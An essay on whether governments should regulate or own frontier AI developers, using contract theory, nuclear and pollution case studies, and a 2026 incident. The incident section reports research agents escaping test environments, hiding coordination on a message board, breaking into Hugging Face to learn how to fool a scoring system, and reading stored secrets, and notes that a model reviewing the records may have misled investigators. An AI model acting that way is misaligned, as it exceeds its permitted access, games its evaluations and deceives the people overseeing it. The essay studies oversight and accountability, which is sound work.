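The uninformed government does best by offering a choice of two contracts, 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. An expensive developer takes the smaller contract, which just covers its costs, because it would lose 8 on the larger one. A cheap developer earns 8 from either, so a small extra payment is enough to make it choose the larger. The public gains 24 from the cheap developer and 16 from the expensive one, an average of 20.

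The government buys only 4 units from the expensive developer because a cheap one can pretend to be expensive and keep 2 on every unit in that contract. Cutting the contract from 6 units to 4 costs the public 2 when the developer is expensive, but lowers the rent by 4 when the developer is cheap. The public loses 5 on average because the government doesn't know the developer's costs, of which 4 is overpayment and 1 comes from safety work that isn't done.

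Baron and Myerson also considered paying the firm the whole value of what it produces. In the example, the government would pay 10y − y²/2 for y units of work. The developer would choose the right amount, 8 or 6 units, but keep the entire gain of 25. Sappington and Stiglitz's auction uses the same payment, but competing bidders return the gain in advance. A government that needs safety work from an existing developer has no other bidders.

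### Auditing the developer's claim

A government can also pay to find out whether a claim is true. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) finds that the regulator's best policy is to audit a firm that reports high costs and order a refund if its true costs turn out to be lower. Low reports need no audit, because a firm gains nothing by understating its costs.

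Suppose the government in the example audits half of all high-cost claims, always discovers the true cost, and takes back the whole overpayment. This halves the expected gain from lying. The government can then afford to buy 5 units from the expensive developer, the cheap developer's rent falls to 5, and the public gains 22.25 on average before paying for the audits. A quarter of cases lead to an audit, so auditing is worthwhile if each audit costs less than 9.

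### What an owner learns, and what it gives up

The government could also buy the developer and read its accounts. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, argues that an owner has privileged access to this information. The owner decides, for example, how fast to depreciate equipment and what one part of the company charges another, and can use these choices to shape what outsiders learn. Schmidt presumed that the British government found it harder to get detailed information about British Telecom after selling it. In his view, a company cannot transfer this access to a regulator by contract, because it is one of the residual rights that come with ownership.

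In Schmidt's model, a manager can make low costs more likely through effort, such as finding cheaper suppliers. A state owner sees the cost, buys the right amount of work and pays no rent. But it cannot promise in advance to reward low costs or punish high ones, so a manager on a fixed wage makes no special effort. A private owner who runs the company keeps the rent if costs are low, and will work for it. In the example, low costs are worth 14 to the public, 8 to the private owner and nothing to the state's manager, so the private owner makes too little effort and the state's manager makes even less.

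State ownership does better than regulation only if its better information makes up for weaker effort. Suppose the developer has an even chance of low costs only because a private owner works to lower them, and that this chance falls to q under state ownership. The public then gains 18 + 14q on average, which exceeds the 20 it gains under regulation only if q is above 1/7.

| Arrangement in the example | Work bought if costs are low | Work bought if costs are high | Average gain to the public |
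|---|---|---|---|
| Government knows the cost, developer stays private | 8 | 6 | 25 |
| Regulator believes every claim | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Regulator offers the best two contracts | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Regulator also audits half of high-cost claims | 8 | 5 | 22.25, less the cost of audits |
| State owner, chance of low costs falls to 1 in 4 | 8 | 6 | 21.5 |
| State owner, chance of low costs falls to 1 in 7 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

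State ownership does better than the best contracts unless the state owner's chance of low costs falls below 1 in 7, a very large drop. But if an audit costs less than 3, regulators that audit do better than a state owner whose chance of low costs falls to 1 in 4.

These figures count the rent as lost to the public. In Schmidt's model, the government recovers it, because it first sells the company to a buyer who pays in advance for the expected rent. Frontier developers are already private, so the government cannot recover the rent this way. But a state that bought a developer at its full market price would be paying the owners for the rents they expected to earn, about 4 in the example, and would come out ahead only if the chance of low costs stayed above roughly 3 in 7. Taking the shares without payment, as Ackerman wants, would avoid that expense.

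Schmidt said the main drawback of his model was that it assumed, without explaining why, that an owner sees more. Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig used a similar assumption in 1990 to show why a government might prefer an uninformed regulator, and they also left the assumption unexplained. A state-owned company's managers may also have reasons to keep bad news from ministers, and a ministry with only a few officials would learn mostly what those managers chose to report.

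Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole describe a further weakness of regulation, in work that Schmidt summarises. A private owner and a regulator each offer the manager their own incentives, and neither knows the firm's costs. The manager makes less effort than if the government alone set the incentives.

### Orders instead of payments

Safety regulators usually order a company to do safety work at its own expense rather than paying for it. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem for a government that cannot pay the firm. They found conditions under which the best policy is a simple cap on the firm's price. When those conditions fail, it can be best to set terms that the highest-cost firms cannot meet. The closest equivalent for safety would be one minimum standard for every developer, which might drive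 some of them out.

In the example, a regulator that ordered every developer to do 7 units of work would produce a gain, after the developer's costs, of 31.5 if costs are low and 17.5 if they are high. The average is 24.5, which is 0.5 less than with perfect information. The developer also keeps whatever it saves, so low costs are worth 14 to it, the same as to society. A state owner would need to keep the chance of low costs above about 46% to do as well.

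The developer has to be able to afford this. If developers would close or move abroad rather than spend more than 24 on safety work, one with high safety costs could not do 7 units, which would cost it 28. The regulator could lower the standard to 6, which still gives an average of 24, but a developer that knew this would have good reason to claim it could not afford 7.

A regulator's ignorance about costs is therefore a weak reason to own a developer, as long as the regulator can order the work and check that it gets done. Its ignorance about danger is a stronger reason. In the running example, a licensing official compares a $2 billion delay with $10 billion of expected harm. To change the official's mind, a developer could exaggerate the cost of the delay fivefold or report a 0.4% chance of danger instead of 2%. The official can compare a claimed loss of $10 billion with the company's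 revenue and with rivals' experience. The 2% is harder to check because it comes from unreliable tests and from what the company's own people have noticed.

### What officials could see in 2026

In May 2026 the European Union had a law on frontier models but could not yet enforce it. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its hacking models unprompted. In Europe only Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been able to try Mythos. The institute had none of the AI Act's powers, so access at that stage seems to have depended more on goodwill between testers and developers than on law, and a developer can end that kind of access whenever it likes.

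The Commission's powers began on 2 August, and by the end of the month its AI Office had sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked some of the most advanced developers about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.

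The answers left large gaps, and on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but her officials lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

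Reporting deadlines do not help much with that last difficulty. The AI Act gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most serious ones. After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the Commission confirmed that it had received the company's report but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). In the United States, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face break-in, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

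A state owner would not have to accept a refusal like that. But Baron and Myerson's theory of the regulator's problem and Schmidt's theory of the owner's advantage both assume that somebody running the company knows the truth, and for most of the Hugging Face incident nobody running OpenAI did.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June 2026 it was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, it intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server that all of them used to fetch software. Other agents replied, and they came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

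An internal OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity to the message board and decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents sent the server so much traffic that it failed. The security team opened an incident the next day, took away some of the agents' access and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders of that response did not know the board had existed. They treated the episode as a server problem, and OpenAI resumed testing.

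The test that followed was a very hard hacking exam, and some of its questions may have no solution. On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That evening some agents that could not solve their tasks set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Many recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, and a few refused to join in.

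The agents had already found a way to produce the exam's answers without solving the problems, but they expected the scoring system to detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the exam did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's main servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

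Meanwhile the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. An alert on 19 July finally led to a full investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its investigators had found, and Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note on the server.

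### What a minister would have known

Suppose the US government had owned OpenAI that summer, and a minister had asked its chief executive every week whether anything was wrong. The table's last column is a guess, but the first two come from OpenAI's account and Axios.

| Date in 2026 | What people inside OpenAI knew | What the minister would probably have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing |
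| 27 June | Staff on duty knew of the message board and let the test continue | Nothing, or a minor alert that staff had dealt with |
| 5 July | Security leaders knew that agents had crashed a server, but not about the board | A server had failed and was under repair |
| 17 July | Staff were checking whether the Hugging Face break-in had affected OpenAI | OpenAI might be one of the victims |
| 20 July | Investigators had linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | What had happened, a day before the public |

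The minister would have had the right to know everything, but would have needed to ask the right team the right question. Warnings are also less likely to arrive the more people they have to pass through. If each person who hears a doubtful warning passes it on half the time, a minister three steps above the engineers would hear of one warning in eight, while an inspector who sat with the engineers would hear of one in two. That inspector could work for a licensing agency as easily as for an owner.

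State ownership could have helped identify the source of the attack sooner. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If the state had owned OpenAI, the government would have held both Hugging Face's complaint and OpenAI's records, and could have compared them within hours if the FBI had thought to ask the company. An agency that received incident reports from every company in the industry would have had about the same chance of making the connection.

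OpenAI had built monitors that read the reasoning its models write as they work, but it did not run them on this exam. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved some of its monitoring after learning what the agents did. Even so, a rule requiring developers to monitor every internal test would probably have helped more than a change of owner, and an inspector could check compliance from the records. OpenAI has since adopted a similar requirement for its stronger models.

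OpenAI has also told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false. It took much longer than that to stop the run on 20 September, though that alert may not have counted as very severe. Either an owner or an agency could have asked why it took so long.

Officials who had read METR's earlier work would have had reason to ask in May. That month METR published a report, written with internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on 44 incidents at leading developers. In these incidents, agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments and some by hiding what they had done. Outsiders therefore already understood the general danger while OpenAI's staff were looking at an example of it, but they did not have that example themselves.

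### Six days inside OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days on the premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Most of the records seemed to be missing a small part of what the agent had done, and some appeared to stop early.

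They could investigate only seven agreed questions, which did not include how the agents had learned to behave this way in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, or whether its fixes would work. OpenAI did its own investigation and found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden means to get around obstacles, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

METR's team also could not use the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting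 investigators in future had influenced its drafting and its handling of the cuts, but it stood by its findings.

The three researchers also could not read all the records in six days, because most ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and described the agents too favorably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

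A state owner could have lifted most of these limits. It could have let its investigators question the model and search the training data, and given them six months. But they would still have needed AI to read the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a proper investigation requires investigators to be able to run the models, see full records, interview staff and search the training data. A law could give an agency all these powers without changing who owns the developer.

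Developers might object that giving outsiders access to their systems would expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also want to protect their designs.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI did in July. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers were working inside the company. They have company computers, an office and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what they cannot see, including customers' data, confidential legal advice and, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because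 evaluators may also work for its rivals. That would be less of a worry with government inspectors, whom the law could bind to secrecy and bar from working for competitors.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a cut was unjustified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's evaluators have three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

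Anthropic says that evaluators must also be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial reliance on it. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, fits that description badly. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Paying evaluators from a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would at least end the direct payments.

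Six people is also a small number. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. His firm sells security services, but METR's experience with the 1,300 records supports him. If a government inspector cost $500,000 a year, an agency with a $500 million budget could place 200 in each of five developers. A state that owned the developers would need such inspectors just as much, because ministers could not read the records themselves.

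An on-site inspector also depends on what employees are willing to say. In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its outside assessors when it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

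Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a team that saw something strange in May would be less likely to tell an inspector if its members thought they could be fired for it. Congress could make it illegal to punish employees for talking to an inspector. A state owner could tell its managers not to punish them, but staff would have to trust the managers to obey.

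## When the owner is also the regulator

A government inspector checking a state-owned AI developer would work for the developer's owner. The developer's managers would answer to ministers, and the head of the inspectorate might answer to the same ones. Governments have long run power stations, hospitals, waterworks and weapons factories that have to obey safety and pollution laws. Their record of policing these facilities gives some idea of how well a state could police AI developers it owned.

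### Why a government finds it hard to punish itself

Most regulators rely on fines. In the running example, a fine of about $1.5 billion would make it cheaper for a private developer to wait three months than to release a doubtful model. If the state owned the developer, the same fine would move money from one public account to another and leave taxpayers no better or worse off. Teodoro and Konisky (2015) point out in *Environmental Regulation* that a fine on a public agency penalises the same public that the regulator serves. Regulators also cannot easily threaten to close a public body that provides an essential service. The US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy for polluting.

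A fine might still embarrass the managers of a state-owned developer or use up money they wanted for something else. But a minister who wanted the model early could make up the loss, and managers who expected this would have little to fear from the fine.

The best-known essay on the problem is *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), by the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal. It examines policies that require one public agency to change the behaviour of another. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) lists the obstacles they found. The government can threaten to stop paying a private hospital for its patients' care, but the health department had no such hold over the government's own hospitals for veterans, which Congress funded separately. Public bodies also have duties that compete with the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority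 (TVA), a federal electricity company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities because its mission was to supply cheap power to poor people. Finally, no agency controls another's staff or budget, and each can look for allies elsewhere in government.

TVA's Tellico Dam shows how much such allies can help. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2016) recounts how TVA lost a series of disputes over environmental laws, with regulators and in the courts, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. A private company can lobby Congress too, but it cannot present its project as the government's own.

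Koppell was not convinced that these problems are unique to public bodies. Wilson and Rachal drew their examples only from public institutions, so they had no evidence that private ones are easier to regulate. Cutting off a private hospital's money would also harm its patients, and regulators of private companies often have competing goals, as when the Federal Aviation Administration had to promote airlines as well as keep them safe. Koppell compared existing case studies of regulating public and private bodies and found no dramatic differences, though the public bodies had a distinctive culture and the courts were involved to a different degree. He called this a pilot study, and it used only a few cases.

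In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot take a polluting federal department to court. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001) reports that the Supreme Court has accepted that one federal agency can have a genuine legal dispute with another. But the Justice Department, which acts as the lawyer for nearly all of them, has refused since the Reagan administration to let them sue each other, on the theory that the president should settle disputes inside the executive branch. The EPA can issue orders and penalties that a polluting department cannot contest in court, which ought to make it stronger, but some officials told Davies and Probst that the EPA was "toothless" without the threat of a lawsuit.

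Outside regulators have also had trouble penalizing federal agencies. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past breaches of two pollution laws, because Congress had not clearly agreed to such fines. Congress changed one of the laws that year to allow them. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens, angry about a penalty against an Army base in Alaska, added a clause to a spending bill that stopped the military from paying environmental penalties without specific approval from Congress.

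Embarrassment may matter even more than the law. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the government's role was to investigate a private company. If it had owned OpenAI, it would have had to announce that its own agents had attacked a private firm. After the agents hijacked a German wiki, it would have had to announce an intrusion in an allied country. Ministers would have strong reasons to delay such a report, and officials who depended on them for promotion might not write it.

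Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They suggested that people who wanted the state to regulate more might do better to leave the daily management of industry in private hands. If the same is true of AI, the argument from catastrophe would support regulation over ownership, because a state that bought a developer to control it might lose some of the power it had as a regulator.

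### What pollution records show

For nearly forty years almost all the evidence came from case studies, many of them about TVA. Konisky and Teodoro then compared public and private sites under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. For air pollution they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water they studied the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

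Konisky and Teodoro chose these industries because their public and private sites do much the same work, which makes them easier to compare than a town's incinerator and an aluminium smelter. But public sites might still break more rules for reasons unrelated to ownership, such as serving poorer areas, so they used regression to estimate the effect of ownership while holding other factors constant. These factors were the size of each site, its earlier violations, differences between states and years, and the income, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county. For water, they also included the source of the supply and the age of the system.

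| What they measured | Average in the data | Difference at public sites | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air: site broke any rule during the year | About 11% of sites | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: site had a high-priority violation | About 5% of sites | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations per year | 0.15 per utility | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations per year | 0.69 per utility | 29% more | Yes |
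| Air: violator received any punitive measure | | 1% less likely | No |
| Air: violator received a fine | | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: violator faced formal enforcement | | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages are relative, so the gaps are smaller than they look. Public sites were 9% more likely to break an air pollution rule, which means that about 12 in 100 did so in a year, compared with 11 in 100 private ones. The largest gap was in monitoring violations, which are mostly failures to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro regard these as the best sign of how ownership affects compliance, because health violations can come from a polluted river that the managers do not control.

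Their explanation is that every manager compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. Suppose new filters cost a power plant $10 million, and a plant without them has a 40% chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $12 million, so a private plant buys the filters. If the regulator is 20% less likely to fine a public plant, the chance of a fine falls to 32% and the expected fine to $9.6 million, so the public plant does not buy them. A public manager also has to persuade a council to pay for the filters, and voters may resist higher bills. A private firm can usually pass the cost on to customers, at least if its competitors must buy filters too.

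The study has important limits. Ownership was not random, so public sites may do worse partly because public bodies run difficult sites that no company wants. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals, public sites still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their data record violations and penalties but not motives, so they infer the political reasons from theory and earlier case studies. Official records also miss some violations. Konisky and Teodoro think state officials are, if anything, more likely to leave out those of public utilities, which would mean the true gap is larger.

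In earlier research, Davies and Probst found that governments did worse than private owners under the Clean Water Act, which covers pollution of rivers and lakes, but seemed to do better under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Konisky and Teodoro found the opposite for drinking water, perhaps because they left out the smallest utilities and allowed for more differences between systems. I'd treat the drinking water result as less secure than the Clean Water Act result.

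A bigger problem with applying the study to AI is that most of the public sites belonged to towns and counties. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 were local and only 15 were federal. A federal agency's relationship with a city's power plant is different from the one it would have with a company run by the president's own officials. The study also covers fairly common violations, so it is hard to say how far its findings apply to rare disasters.

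Konisky warned against reading the results as a simple case for privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he says privatisation "could be a solution, but it has to be put in context", since selling public services can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. He and Teodoro also suggest paying public bodies to comply, changing regulators' incentives and publishing more about who breaks the rules.

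### The commission that promoted reactors

The best-documented case of a government body with conflicting duties is the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to control nuclear technology, then a government monopoly. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and required the commission to keep making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. Both historians worked for the commission's successor, which has some interest in looking better than its predecessor, but the episodes they describe support their judgment.

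The commission had a conflict of interest even though it did not own the commercial reactors, because it wanted them built, in large part to compete with the Soviet Union. In 1953 one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that other countries might drift toward Moscow if the Soviets won. Another worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". A government that owned no shares in AI developers but badly wanted them to beat China's would face much the same temptation to regulate them lightly.

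In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes new fuel as it runs, beside Lake Erie in Michigan. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers had reservations, but the commission granted the construction permit. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, protested. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though the accident did no harm outside the plant.

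The conflict also affected funding for safety research. In the 1960s utilities began ordering much larger reactors, and the advisers feared that a core could melt through the protective building if the cooling water escaped. The last defence was an emergency system that would pump in more water. Nobody had tested such a system at realistic scale, and the commission was building an experimental reactor to do so. But it moved money from that project and other safety research to the breeder reactors it wanted to develop. Meanwhile the staff who reviewed applications could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%.

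In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The tests made it much harder to be sure that the emergency systems would work, but they did not prove that the systems would fail, because the model was very different from a real reactor, whose core was 144 inches long.

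The commission tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities and the committee wanted faster licensing, opponents of nuclear power were contesting several new reactors, and the commission's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. The chairman did ask for more money for safety research. But because the commission also promoted reactors, it had a reason to keep the results quiet that an agency without that role would not have had.

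Congress eventually divided the commission. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors. The other agency took over research and weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

In March 1979, four years after the split, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. Many of them had come from the old agency.

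In May 2025 President Trump partly reversed the separation. He ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside its own laboratories, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026. The department was responsible for both meeting the deadline and deciding whether the reactors were safe enough to start.

### A department that polices its own weapons sites

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a regulator and an operating agency, the operating agency kept the nuclear weapons factories. The new regulator had almost no authority over them, and the Energy Department wrote and enforced most of its own nuclear safety rules. Private contractors did the daily work, an arrangement the state could also use if it owned an AI developer.

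Davies and Probst describe the Energy Department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. In 1995 a group of federal officials estimated that cleaning up the most contaminated federal sites would take 75 years and cost between $234 billion and $389 billion, with the department responsible for most of it. In Davies and Probst's view, money was not the only problem, and the clean-up programme also suffered from bad management and a lack of accountability. Some of the damage dates from the hurry of the Cold War, when private companies also polluted heavily.

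Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible. The Department of Energy owned the plant and Rockwell International ran it. In June 1989 agents from two other federal agencies, the FBI and the EPA, raided it. Rockwell complained that it could not fulfil its contract with the department without breaking waste laws. In 1992 the company pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any official of the department, which had set the production targets.

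Using contractors at least gave the government somebody to fine. When Congress renewed the Price–Anderson nuclear insurance system in 1988, it let the Department of Energy fine contractors that broke the department's safety rules. But it excused several non-profit contractors from paying, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Congress ended that exemption for new contracts in 2005.

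Congress also created an outside body in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can investigate the weapons sites, keep its own inspectors there and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who has to say publicly whether the department accepts each one. The board cannot license plants, close them or fine anybody, so its power comes from the secretary having to make any refusal public.

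Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations at least in part, but the department has often taken years to carry them out. The board also depends on the department for access to sites, staff and documents, and in 2018 a department order narrowed that access. The board objected, and in 2019 Congress gave it a legal right to prompt and unfettered access. An AI safety board with the same design would also have needed Congress to protect its access.

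In the 1990s the department came close to accepting outside regulation of safety. In December 1995 a committee it had set up recommended that outside bodies regulate almost all safety at its nuclear sites. A year later the energy secretary agreed to seek a law that would gradually hand the job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The two agencies then tested the arrangement at a laboratory in California, a facility in Tennessee and another in South Carolina. The commission's staff concluded that outside regulation was feasible and would require few changes to the buildings. The department concluded that the costs and unsolved problems outweighed the benefits, and a new secretary dropped the plan in 1999.

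Both agencies had a stake in their conclusions, since one would have gained authority and the other would have lost it. But the department could end the experiment by not asking Congress for a law, so the owner in effect decided whether anyone else would regulate it.

### A state-owned utility under a separate regulator

France is the main counterexample. EDF runs all 56 of the reactors that supplied most of France's electricity in 2021. The state owned about 84% of EDF that year and bought the remaining shares in 2023. Since 2006 an independent authority, the ASN, has regulated EDF. Five commissioners led the ASN, three chosen by the president and one by the head of each chamber of parliament. Each served a single six-year term, and the government could not dismiss them for decisions it disliked.

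The authority had already shown that it would stop the state's reactors. In September 2017 it ordered EDF to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, because an earthquake might break a canal embankment and flood the site.

EDF faced a harder test in October 2021, when a routine inspection found cracks in pipes at Civaux, in western France. The pipes were part of the system that injects cooling water in an emergency, and they had cracked through stress corrosion, which occurs when water attacks metal under strain. EDF shut its four newest and largest reactors in December, and by the following spring it had stopped 12 because of the problem. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, gas was scarce, and France needed the electricity. EDF's nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than thirty years, and the company lost €17.9 billion, partly because the government had made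 it sell power at low prices to hold down bills.

EDF decided on these shutdowns itself, so the ASN did not have to order them. The ASN asked for information, examined EDF's plan for checking the other reactors and judged it appropriate in July 2022. In March 2023 EDF reported a much deeper crack at its Penly plant, in a place where it had not expected one. The crack was up to 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. The ASN told EDF to revise its inspection plan.

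It is hard to know how much credit the separate regulator deserves. EDF's engineers may have stopped the reactors because they thought it right, or because they expected the regulator to order it if they did not. Either way, the owner lost billions during an energy crisis and the inspections continued. The regulator was more flexible about river temperatures, a less dangerous matter. In the hot summer of 2022, it temporarily let several plants release warmer water into rivers than their permits allowed, because the country needed the power.

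In January 2025 the ASN merged with the IRSN, the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, to form a new authority, the ASNR. Until then, the institute had given the regulator technical opinions and normally published them, so outsiders could see when the regulator went against its experts. The government wanted quicker decisions because it was planning new reactors. The institute's staff protested, and the National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023, but parliament approved it in 2024. The law still requires the authority to distinguish the staff who do technical assessments from those who prepare decisions.

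The merger leaves the regulator separate from EDF but removes an outside second opinion. That could matter for AI, where expert testers may disagree even more about what a result means. If METR had been a department of the agency that decided whether to allow GPT-5.6 Sol, the public might have heard of only one of METR's three estimates.

### Rules that governments have agreed to

Governments wrote the lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission into the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994. It requires each member country to have a regulator with enough authority, skill, money and staff, and to keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty does not ban state ownership, and France, whose nuclear operator is state-owned, is a member. Enforcement is weak because countries report on themselves and question one another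 at regular meetings, and nobody can impose a penalty.

The convention covers only civilian power plants on land. It excludes weapons factories, military reactors and research laboratories, so it would never have applied to Rocky Flats. An AI treaty with the same gap would not cover a defence ministry's model, which might be the most capable one in the country.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has broader guidelines on state-owned companies, last revised in 2024. It recommends that governments clearly separate their role as owner from their other roles, especially market regulation, and that state companies have to obey the same general laws and rules as private ones. The guidelines are voluntary, and these recommendations are mainly meant to protect fair competition by stopping a government from bending the rules in favour of its own company. The nuclear convention is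 meant to stop a government from bending them in favour of a technology. A government that owned one AI developer and licensed the rest would have both problems.

### What separation takes

The nuclear cases differ in who ran the sites, who checked them and what the checker could do.

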